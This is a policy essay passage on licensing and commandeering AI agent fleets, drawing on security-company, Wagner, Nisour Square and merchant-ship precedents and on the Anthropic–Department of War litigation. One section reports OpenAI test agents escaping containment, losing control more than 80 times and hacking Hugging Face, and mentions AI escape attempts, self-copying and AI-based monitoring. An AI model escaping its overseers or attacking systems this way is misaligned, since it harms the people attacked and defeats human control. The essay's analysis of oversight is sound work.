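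Companies must keep records of their staff, where each guard works and which firearms they issue. Inspectors can enter their premises to examine these records, and the regulator can suspend or withdraw a company's registration. A client who knowingly or carelessly hires an unregistered company also commits an offence, which gives clients a reason to check that a company is registered.

A separate law covers guns. The company holds the firearm licence, and any guard who carries a gun must first prove competence. In March 2025 the police ministry proposed further limits on guns in places such as shopping centres, and on rubber bullets and tear gas. Companies objected that their guards would face armed robbers without adequate weapons. To set a weapons limit, a regulator must judge how much force a legitimate guard needs, which depends partly on the criminals the guard is likely to face.

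South Africa requires separate permission for security work abroad. In the 1990s Executive Outcomes, a company staffed largely by former South African soldiers, fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone. A 1998 South African law then banned fighting for private gain and required government approval for other military or security help in a foreign conflict. The company soon closed. In 2005 Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty under this law over a coup plot in Equatorial Guinea and paid a fine of 3 million rand. But many South Africans took security jobs in Iraq without permission, and few faced charges.

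### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company protecting State Department staff, fired into traffic at Nisour Square in Baghdad. They killed 17 civilians, by Iraq's count. Most of the guards were military veterans and would have met the vetting and training requirements of most licensing laws.

Iraq required security companies to hold a licence, and Iraqi officials said Blackwater's had lapsed. The licensing rule made little difference, because an order from the former occupation authority gave contractors immunity from Iraqi courts for anything they did under their contracts. Iraq wanted the company out, but the US State Department kept using it and renewed its contract the following year.

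Only the United States could prosecute these guards, and it was unclear whether its law covered them. The law clearly applied to contractors who supported the Defense Department, but the guards worked for the State Department. In 2009 a judge dismissed the case because prosecutors had relied on statements the guards had made under threat of losing their jobs. An appeals court revived it, and in 2014 a jury convicted four men. After further appeals and retrials, one received a life sentence for murder and the others between 12 and 15 years. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

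Better vetting would probably not have prevented the shooting. Iraq had no power to punish a company working on its territory, so a licence gave Blackwater little reason to be careful.

### Three states and a code of conduct

A year after the shooting, 17 states endorsed the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had prepared. About 60 states now support it. It is not a treaty. Its drafters restated 27 existing legal obligations and added 73 recommended practices, which they divided among three kinds of state:

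| State | Main tasks | At Nisour Square | For an agent fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting state, which hires the company | Choose companies carefully, write limits into contracts, keep certain tasks for officials | United States | A government that hires a company's agents |
| Territorial state, where the company works | License companies on its soil, investigate abuses | Iraq | The state that hosts the chips, or the one whose systems the agents enter |
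| Home state, where the company is based | Authorise its services, including those abroad | United States | The state where the operator is based |

The territorial state is hard to identify for AI agents because they can run in one country and do harm in another. At Nisour Square, the guards worked and did harm in the same country, Iraq. A government that hosts the agents' chips can inspect the data centre and have it cut off the operator, but it may suffer no harm and so have little reason to act. A government whose ports or hospitals the agents attack has a strong reason to act, but may have no data centre to inspect.

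Some home states go further than the Montreux recommendations. Since 2015 Switzerland has banned companies based there from taking a direct part in hostilities abroad and required them to declare foreign security work in advance.

The industry also has its own International Code of Conduct, which dates from 2010. Companies that sign it agree to vet and train their guards, keep weapons registers, report incidents and use firearms mainly against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Independent auditors check a company's management against a recognised standard, such as ISO 18788. An association of companies, governments and civil society groups in Geneva then decides on certification and hears complaints. Its harshest penalty is expulsion, which matters to companies whose customers insist on membership, as several governments do, but not to a company that works for a warlord.

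A working group of the UN Human Rights Council has been discussing stronger international rules since 2019. In 2023 the council extended the group's mandate for three years. By 2025 the group had produced several drafts, but governments still disagreed about whether the rules should be a binding treaty.

### Wagner and the force a state prefers not to license

Russia bans mercenaries and has no licence for private military companies. Its parliament considered bills to create one but passed none. From 2014 the Wagner group nevertheless fought in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and other African countries, while Russian officials denied any connection with it. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Wagner's head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, recruited from prisons. American officials estimated in December 2022 that Wagner had 50,000 fighters in Ukraine, 40,000 of them convicts. President Putin later said that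 the state had paid the group about 86 billion roubles (roughly $1 billion) in a year.

On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all such formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin, who had been feuding with the minister for months, refused. On 24 June his men occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several aircraft and sent a column towards Moscow. The column turned back the same day after Belarus's president brokered a deal. In July Putin told the newspaper *Kommersant* that Wagner did not exist in law. Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August.

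Licensing rules like South Africa's would have excluded most of Wagner's convicts and its heavy weapons. But the Russian government, which would have had to enforce the rules, was supplying the weapons and found an unlicensed force useful because it could deny responsibility for it. By the time the defence ministry tried to bring Wagner under formal control, the group was strong enough to resist. A state that came to rely on agent fleets for policing or defence before licensing them could face a similar problem.

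### Registering agents that can be copied

South Africa's register took decades to reach 2.7 million people. The illustrative cluster described earlier could start a million agents at once and delete them an hour later, so registering each agent would be useless.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks an agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. The 17 copies could count as one agent or as 17. Over time an agent may also receive a new model, instructions and memories, until nothing of the original is left.

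*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things an identifier could name: the trained model, an agent configured for a job, a single running process, and authority a person has delegated. Everyone who used a model would share its identifier, while an identifier for each process might last only seconds. The most useful record for a licence is therefore the chain of delegated authority, which leads back to whoever gave the order.

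Current practice is far from this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys. If ten agents use one key, the log records the key but not which agent acted.

Hadfield (2026) proposed registers for both leading AI models and autonomous agents in *Legal Infrastructure*. A later scheme by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) works like a vehicle licence plate. An independent registry ties each agent to a legal person and issues an identifier that does not reveal that person's name. If the agent causes harm, investigators can ask the registry for the name. The registry would also have to track which agents were copied from which, and handle agents that last 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Hadfield and colleagues think the industry could start with existing technical standards,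 without new law.

### Permissions and logs

Arbel and colleagues would give each registered fleet a secret digital key, which the AI system managing the fleet would hold at first. The manager could give copies of itself and other agents tokens, which are digital passes for limited tasks. One agent might be able to read network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A public registry could list the limits, such as a ceiling of $10,000, a single market or an expiry date. Before accepting an instruction, a bank's software would check that the agent's token allowed it.

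These limits resemble a guard's permission to carry a pistol but not a rifle. However, a token restrains an agent only if the system it contacts checks the token. Agents that broke into a power company's network would not ask the company for approval first, so a licence would also need physical or technical barriers, such as keeping some agents off the public internet.

The owner can also widen an agent's permissions in seconds. A regulator could require approval before any fleet gained access to listed systems, such as power grids, which would create a record of part of the conversion. Long chains of delegation between agents are still hard to control. Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received, but Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard that verifies this across several steps. They also point out that the same agent can respond differently to the same input, so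 verifying its identity does not guarantee how it will behave.

If each action carries a signed token, investigators can use the log to trace it through every delegation to the owner. Such logs could be better evidence than the guards' compelled statements, which nearly ended the Nisour Square prosecution. The right to silence does not cover software or, under American law, companies. But the operator keeps the logs, so a licence would have to require copies outside the operator's control.

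### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. "Thin identity" means knowing which human is behind an agent. "Thick identity" means knowing which group of agents shares a goal, so that the law can penalise the right group. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour.

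They propose to solve both problems with the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and any action signed with its key would legally be its own. An A-corp could not argue that one of its agents had acted outside its job, as an employer sometimes can about a guard.

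The argument for thick identity assumes that agents need money and compute, whatever goal they pursue. If the A-corp holds both, the agents that manage it have reason to obey the law, because fines would leave them with less. They also have reason to give wide powers only to other agents that share their goals. Managers who choose badly waste the A-corp's assets, and it eventually fails, so over time the surviving A-corps should behave like single actors that respond to penalties. The theory does not require agents to be conscious or to fear punishment, but nobody has tested whether A-corps would develop this way.

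An A-corp could let dangerous agents accumulate resources openly while behaving well, then misuse those resources. Arbel and colleagues reply that the state could see and confiscate registered assets, whereas unregistered agents would gather resources in hiding. This reply is convincing as long as the state can still shut down the compute, but it doesn't address owners who want the harm, such as a businessman who orders his A-corp to attack a rival and might accept losing everything it owns.

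Governments have begun to consider similar ideas. On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for companies run entirely by AI agents. These companies would have to include "Automatizada" in their names and pay for harm out of their own assets. Arbel and colleagues object in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the bill includes no register, digital keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might not be able to find the company responsible. The historian Yuval Noah Harari opposes the whole idea, warning that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (July 2026), Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, announced a plan to try another version under a regulator's supervision.

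Hadfield and colleagues doubt that accountability requires a new legal person such as the A-corp. Ordinary companies can already own agents and pay for the harm those agents do, and a new legal person might help owners avoid liability. This objection is persuasive for agents that could be used for coercion, because a licence needs a human or company that gives the orders, and an A-corp would add another layer between them and the victim.

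### Liability, bonds and insurance

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case and argues that operators cannot escape liability by pointing out that agents are unpredictable, because that unpredictability is a known risk. It is still unsettled whether an operator should pay even when it took every reasonable precaution.

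Arbel and colleagues would normally limit A-corp owners' losses to what they invested, partly to encourage registration. Suppose an owner puts $1 million into an A-corp and its agents cause $40 million of damage to a port. The port could recover $1 million. It could recover more if a court held the owner personally liable, for example because the owner had given the A-corp too little money for its risks or had ordered the attack.

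Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, deals with this shortfall through three levels of registration:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration records defined attributes and gives the operator legal protections as a reward for signing up.
- Full registration requires a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum, and an agreed way to settle disputes.

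In the port example, a $10 million bond would raise the port's maximum recovery from $1 million to $11 million, still little more than a quarter of its losses. Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain jointly. He expects the register to give insurers the information they need, and thinks the system could then sustain itself without government mandates. Arbel and colleagues see no need for a blockchain and believe the law must eventually make registration compulsory, because a stranger injured by an agent never had the chance to ask for its credentials. The case for compulsory registration is even stronger when agents could be used for coercion, because someone planning an attack has no use for the rewards of registering.

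The insurance market isn't ready for AI agents. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that existing policies often cover agent risks without pricing them, while a growing number of insurers exclude them. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes how the agent OpenClaw irreversibly deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and treats how to price such risks as an open problem. Insurers also rarely cover deliberate harm by the policyholder, and since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed cyberattacks. Compulsory insurance could therefore help the victims of accidents, but it might pay nothing when an operator or a government used agents as weapons.

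### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

During tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A coalition of 15 states says the breach lasted days (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group says that hundreds of agents were involved and that OpenAI knew they were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

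California sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models while experimenting with them, missed clear signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem.

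Registration would have done little to help find the culprit. Hadfield and colleagues note that investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI without a register. An identifier might have sped this up, but only if the agents had carried it when they left the test environment. Registration alone would not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI was already one of the best-known AI companies in the world, and registering it would not have secured its test environment.

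The proposals also leave a gap in testing, where these incidents began. Arbel and colleagues would require registration for agents that deal with the public, but test agents are not supposed to reach the public at all. A licence for the whole organisation could cover testing too, just as a security company answers for its guards during training. It could set minimum standards for containing and monitoring test agents. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the evaluation group METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain those models through written instructions.

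The clearest benefit of licensing would have been access to records. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. South African inspectors can examine a security company's records as a condition of its registration. A similar condition could have required OpenAI to report each loss of control within days, and the state might then have learned of the early ones before July. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily publish regular reports that include agents' attempts to escape.

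A licence would also give the state a stronger penalty. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each of the two OpenAI entities would owe $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. The state is also asking for repayment of victims' losses and a court order against the practices. Under a licence, a regulator could suspend the company's permission to test dangerous agents, which would cost the company far more than the fine without interrupting service for ordinary users.

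### Open models and unregistered operators

Anyone can download an open model and run it without telling a developer or a regulator. Arbel and colleagues mention that after OpenAI released a model, other people made a version with most of the safeguards removed. A person who uses such a model for an attack is unlikely to register first.

South Africa deals with unlicensed guards partly by punishing the clients who hire them. Arbel and colleagues would do the same for AI agents by requiring businesses to check their credentials and holding those that did not jointly liable. Unregistered agents would then struggle to open bank accounts or make contracts. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits could push these agents towards cryptocurrencies, where nobody checks identities. The checks also would not stop an attack that required no contract or payment.

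Compute limits the size of an unregistered fleet. A small group could run a modest fleet on one server unnoticed, but on the earlier assumptions 100,000 agents would need about 5,000 H100s. Buying that many would be expensive, and an operator that rented them would have to pass its cloud provider's customer checks where the law required them. Compulsory registration could therefore work reasonably well against large domestic fleets, even if it missed most small ones. The small fleets it missed could still do serious harm if a few hundred capable agents were enough to shut down a hospital.

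Some unregistered agents may have no operator to punish. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 warning from Anthropic that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Other agents may have operators whom a government protects. A state that wanted deniable cyberattacks could let a private company run an unregistered fleet on a large cluster, as Russia let Wagner fight without a licence. Foreign governments could do little through licensing if the home state refused to enforce it.

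## Keeping a state power to take command in an emergency

A state can leave an asset in private hands in peacetime and keep a legal power to direct it in an emergency. This is less demanding than licensing, which requires the state to supervise the owner all the time. Supporters see civilian assets that could be turned into force as a reserve. No country could afford to keep hundreds of airliners or a million AI chips idle in case of war, but it can borrow them from companies that use them every day. The state then needs rules on who may call up the asset, on what grounds and at what price.

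### Merchant ships as warships

In July 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia sent two ships under a merchant flag from the Black Sea through the Turkish straits, which treaties closed to warships. In the Red Sea their crews raised the naval flag, mounted guns and began seizing neutral ships, including the British steamer *Malacca*. Britain protested and got the *Malacca* back, but the law was unclear about when a merchant ship became a warship.

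The Seventh Hague Convention of 1907 set the conditions for converting a merchant ship into a warship. The state must take direct authority over the ship, control it and accept responsibility for it. The ship must carry the outward marks of its country's warships. Its commander must be a commissioned officer whose name is on the navy's list, and the crew must be under military discipline and obey the laws of war. The state must also add the ship to its published list of warships as soon as possible. Delegates could not agree on whether a state may convert a ship on the high seas, so they left that part of the Russian case unsettled.

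The convention leaves payment to national law. Two days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Britain issued an order for requisitioning ships. Under the order, owners would be paid an amount that an arbitrator would set if they and the government could not agree. The liner *Canberra* sailed with troops five days after the order. Most of the requisitioned ships carried men and supplies and kept their merchant crews, so Britain did not make them warships in the Hague sense. They were still targets, and Argentine missiles destroyed the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, killing 12 people.

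Under a similar rule for AI agents, a government that used a company's fleet of agents against an enemy would have to put a named officer in charge and accept responsibility for the results. Russia's denial of its connection with Wagner would have broken such a rule. A requirement for outward marks would be harder to apply to AI agents, because many cyber operations depend on the target not knowing who is attacking.

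### The airlines' bargain

The US Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, relies on contracts. Airlines pledge aircraft and crews to the military and in return can compete for the government's peacetime passenger and cargo business. An airline that pledges more can receive a larger share. In 2021, 24 airlines had pledged about 450 aircraft.

The military can call up the fleet in three stages, for a regional crisis, a major war and a national mobilisation. Once called up, airlines have 24 to 48 hours to make their aircraft available. They still operate the aircraft with their own crews, but the military assigns the missions and pays rates set in advance. The government can also insure the aircraft when commercial insurers will not cover a war zone.

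The military first called up aircraft in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and moved to the second stage in January 1991. It called up the first stage again for the Iraq war in 2003 and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021. The evacuation used only 18 aircraft from six airlines, which carried evacuees onwards from bases outside the country.

The bargain works because carrying soldiers is much like carrying tourists, and because airlines want government business. But an airline with plenty of better-paid work has less reason to join. After the Gulf War, some airlines complained that competitors had taken their customers while their aircraft were away.

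### Compulsory powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to put defence orders ahead of all others. A company that receives one of these "rated orders" must generally accept it and pass the priority on to its own suppliers. The company charges its normal price, and section 707 protects it from being sued by the customers it keeps waiting, so those customers bear the loss. The president does not have to declare an emergency, only find that the order serves national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include disaster response and critical infrastructure.

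The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A year earlier the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no law authorised it.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close radio stations, or let the government take them over and use them, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The president can do the same with wire communications, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, and control must end within six months after the war or threat ends. Congress wrote these provisions for telegraphs and radio masts. They could plausibly cover the cables that connect a data centre, but it is doubtful that they cover the chips inside.

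| | Ship conversion | Civil Reserve Air Fleet | Defense Production Act | Communications Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The government whose flag the ship flies | The head of US Transportation Command, with the Defense Secretary's approval | The president, usually through a department | The president |
| Trigger | War, as national law provides | A need for more airlift | A finding that the order serves national defence | A proclaimed war, threat of war or, for radio, other emergency |
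| Payment | Set by national law | Contract rates, plus peacetime business | The normal price | Fair compensation; an owner who disputes the sum gets 75 per cent and can sue for more |
| Review | Courts that ruled on captured ships | Contract appeals | Appeal to the agency, then the courts | The courts, mainly over payment |

In each case, an owner who objects will usually get a hearing only after the state has taken control of the asset. This delay is deliberate, because a power that had to wait for a trial would be useless in an emergency. As a result, compensation protects owners much better than it protects anyone the state uses the asset against.

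### Calling up chips and clusters

A rated order for chips would move the military to the front of Nvidia's queue. It would not produce more chips quickly, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, where the Act does not apply. Ordering time on existing clusters would be faster. Suppose the government took 50,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's New Carlisle site, about 6 per cent of the total. On the earlier assumptions, that would run a million agents. Amazon would receive its usual price, while its tenant, Anthropic, would lose the computing power and could not sue Amazon over the loss.

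A pledged reserve would spread the burden more predictably. If the owners of the five largest sites each promised 5 per cent of their capacity for a first stage, the government could call on about 240,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run nearly five million agents. Owners would know the conditions and the price in advance. No such agreement covered Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, so Musk made the decisions himself.

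An operator can clear chips of other work within hours, but secret military work also needs vetted staff, separate networks and an approved model. A reserve would be slow unless operators arranged and rehearsed all this beforehand. Attracting members could also be difficult, because the largest AI companies earn most of their money outside government work, and access to government contracts would tempt them less than it tempts a cargo airline.

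A state that wanted more control could take partial custody without buying the company. The United States already has several models:

- **A golden share.** In 2025 the government received one in US Steel, which lets the president block certain decisions, such as closing plants. A similar share in an AI company could carry a veto over selling a cluster or moving it abroad.
- **Conservatorship.** Since 2008 a federal regulator has held the powers of the directors and shareholders of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which have kept operating. A regulator could take over a failing or dangerous AI company in the same way.
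- **Public ownership with a private operator.** The government owns the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and pays a contractor to run it. It could build its own clusters on this model and leave existing ones alone.

Some writers expect the state to go further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would take charge of building superintelligent AI, because it would not let start-ups control such a powerful technology. He thought this might look more like defence contracting than outright nationalisation. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued the same year that the government was more likely to tighten its control through many smaller measures, which they called soft nationalisation.

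All of these arrangements would make it easier for a government to use the clusters. They would do less to stop an owner from converting one before officials noticed. They also rely on the government itself not to misuse the capacity, a danger that a later section covers.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026 the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, an AI developer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, some through contractors. In July 2025 the military signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

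That autumn the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

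Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

The government argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a memorandum that the company could change how the model behaved. He later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to the two bans. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Press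 reports connected this with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government took these events as signs that Claude might not be available when soldiers needed it. According to Lawfare's summary of the case, it also feared that Anthropic might build in hidden restrictions to suit its own moral views.

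Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data. It had been open about both limits, which existed only in the contract. The company could not see the military's requests to Claude, or alter or switch off a model already installed on military systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had no objection to the operation that one of its executives had asked about. He had also offered several times to help the military move to another supplier. The company maintained that the government was punishing it for its public statements.

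### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, DC, because different courts hear cases under the two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed a financial risk to one company against interference in how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the sequence of rulings.

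On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reasonable basis for suspecting Anthropic of that. The government had first warned that the company could shut Claude down during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that many suppliers could make such changes. She also noted that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat, and that Michael emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond, and had no legal authority to order contractors to boycott it.

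The appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two to one. The law it applied, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might have no switch for turning Claude off, but it shaped each new version through training, and the military could not keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The majority found that the military had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI.

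Judge Karen Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The different wording of the laws explains much of the disagreement, and the appeals court said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the law in her case. But the two courts also drew opposite conclusions about whether the government had punished speech. The dispute was about how far the government could go beyond ending its own purchases, since Lin's ruling expressly left the military free to choose another supplier.

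The military can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Congress may also intervene. A defence bill under discussion in July would have barred the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms (*Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026)).

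### Whether the state could have commandeered Claude

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. Under the Act's regulations, a company may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were regular terms. The government could have replied that Anthropic had already rewritten its terms for military customers, and that lifting a ban that existed only in those terms did not require a new product.

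The government's position would have been weaker if Claude had refused the work. Training a model to stop refusing arguably creates a different product, and the people best able to do it work for the developer. A navy can put its own crew on a requisitioned ship, but a government that requisitions a cluster may still need the developer's engineers to change how the model behaves or to build the next version, even if it gets a copy of the model along with the chips. Compelling reluctant researchers to do good work is much harder than ordering a company to deliver.

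This dependence also explains why exclusion was a strange substitute for command. It deprived the military of a model whose "exquisite capabilities" Hegseth had praised. Officials kept working with Anthropic elsewhere, and by April the company had given government partners access to its new model, Mythos, which news reports said the National Security Agency was using. The designation made most sense as pressure, either on Anthropic or on the suppliers that would replace it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times what its military agreement was worth. A government that can impose such losses has considerable power over an AI company without formally taking command.

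### When a data centre becomes a target

Military use of a data centre can expose the civilians who depend on it to harm by making it a lawful target. Under the law of armed conflict, an army may attack an object only if it meets a two-part test in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre used to select targets or carry military communications could easily qualify. The United States has not joined the Protocol and reads the test more broadly to include objects that sustain a war effort, which could cover more commercial computing.

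An attack can meet the test and still be unlawful. The attacker must take feasible precautions and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a site runs one military program alongside a hospital's records and a country's card payments, the attacker has to consider how losing the records and payments would affect civilians. But an attacker may not know who uses the site, and lawyers disagree about how much weight to give such indirect harm.

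On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Banks and other businesses lost services. Iran's semi-official Fars news agency said the attack in Bahrain was a response to such centres' support for enemy military and intelligence work. These were ordinary cloud facilities, and the attacker's claim does not show that they met the legal test. Even so, the strikes add credibility to the Iranian threats mentioned earlier against larger AI sites in the Gulf.

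A pledged reserve could make this problem worse. In the legal test, "purpose" means an object's intended future use, so an enemy could argue that a cluster promised to the military was a target before the government called it up. The argument is weak while the pledge depends on an emergency that has not happened, but it becomes much stronger once the government announces the first stage. After that, customers who never agreed to support a war could have their data stored in a lawful target.

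The Protocol also requires states to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as they can. For compute, that would mean putting the reserve in separate buildings, with their own power and network connections, and moving civilian customers out before the military moved in. Publishing a list of these buildings, as the Hague rules require for converted ships, would help an enemy spare the others, but it would also identify the listed ones as targets. Separation would also be expensive, because a reserve is affordable only if civilians use the same chips until an emergency. The more strictly a government separates military from civilian compute, the closer it gets to paying for an idle military cluster.

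## Leaving the capacity alone and policing its harmful use

The controls described so far all start with the asset. A state inspects it, restricts its sale, licenses its operator or keeps a right to borrow it. Some critics would leave computing power free of such controls and instead punish people who use it to do harm and make the likely targets harder to damage. States already treat many ordinary things that can kill this way. Almost any driver can hire a van, but someone who drives one into a crowd goes to prison, and cities protect busy squares with steel posts.

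These critics argue that computing has too many uses to be controlled like a weapon, and that the amount of computing power is a poor guide to danger. They also think that defences and institutions matter more than capability, and that controls protect the companies already in the lead.

### Too many harmless users

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is too general-purpose to be governed like nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and the most important political effect of splitting the atom was the bomb. Most uses of AI, by contrast, are likely to be commercial, and many military uses, such as helping staff make decisions, are not weapons. AI might help a country build weapons of mass destruction, but so might more physics PhDs, and no government regulates degrees as it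 regulates weapons.

The essay also argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smuggling, Chinese substitutes and better algorithms weaken control over them. Finally, even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, as the value of engines and electricity did.

Controlling access to AI compute mostly burdens harmless users, because so few users are attackers. Suppose a million customers rent AI compute and ten of them plan an attack. A check that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would give officials about 10,000 harmless customers to investigate, or a thousand for every attacker. This argument against control is much weaker for the largest clusters, because only a few companies run them and a regulator could examine each company without burdening anyone else.

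The claim about uranium is also weaker than it sounds. AI Frontiers calls the present concentration of chip-making temporary, but accepts that export controls can delay competitors from catching up. A delay of a few years could matter a great deal if AI keeps improving quickly.

The essay recommends better standards and reliance on existing regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, instead of nuclear-style control. That would work for an AI system that reads medical scans or helps fly an aircraft. But coercion isn't confined to one industry, and neither body would have authority over a company that used its AI agents against a port.

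### Testing effects instead of counting chips

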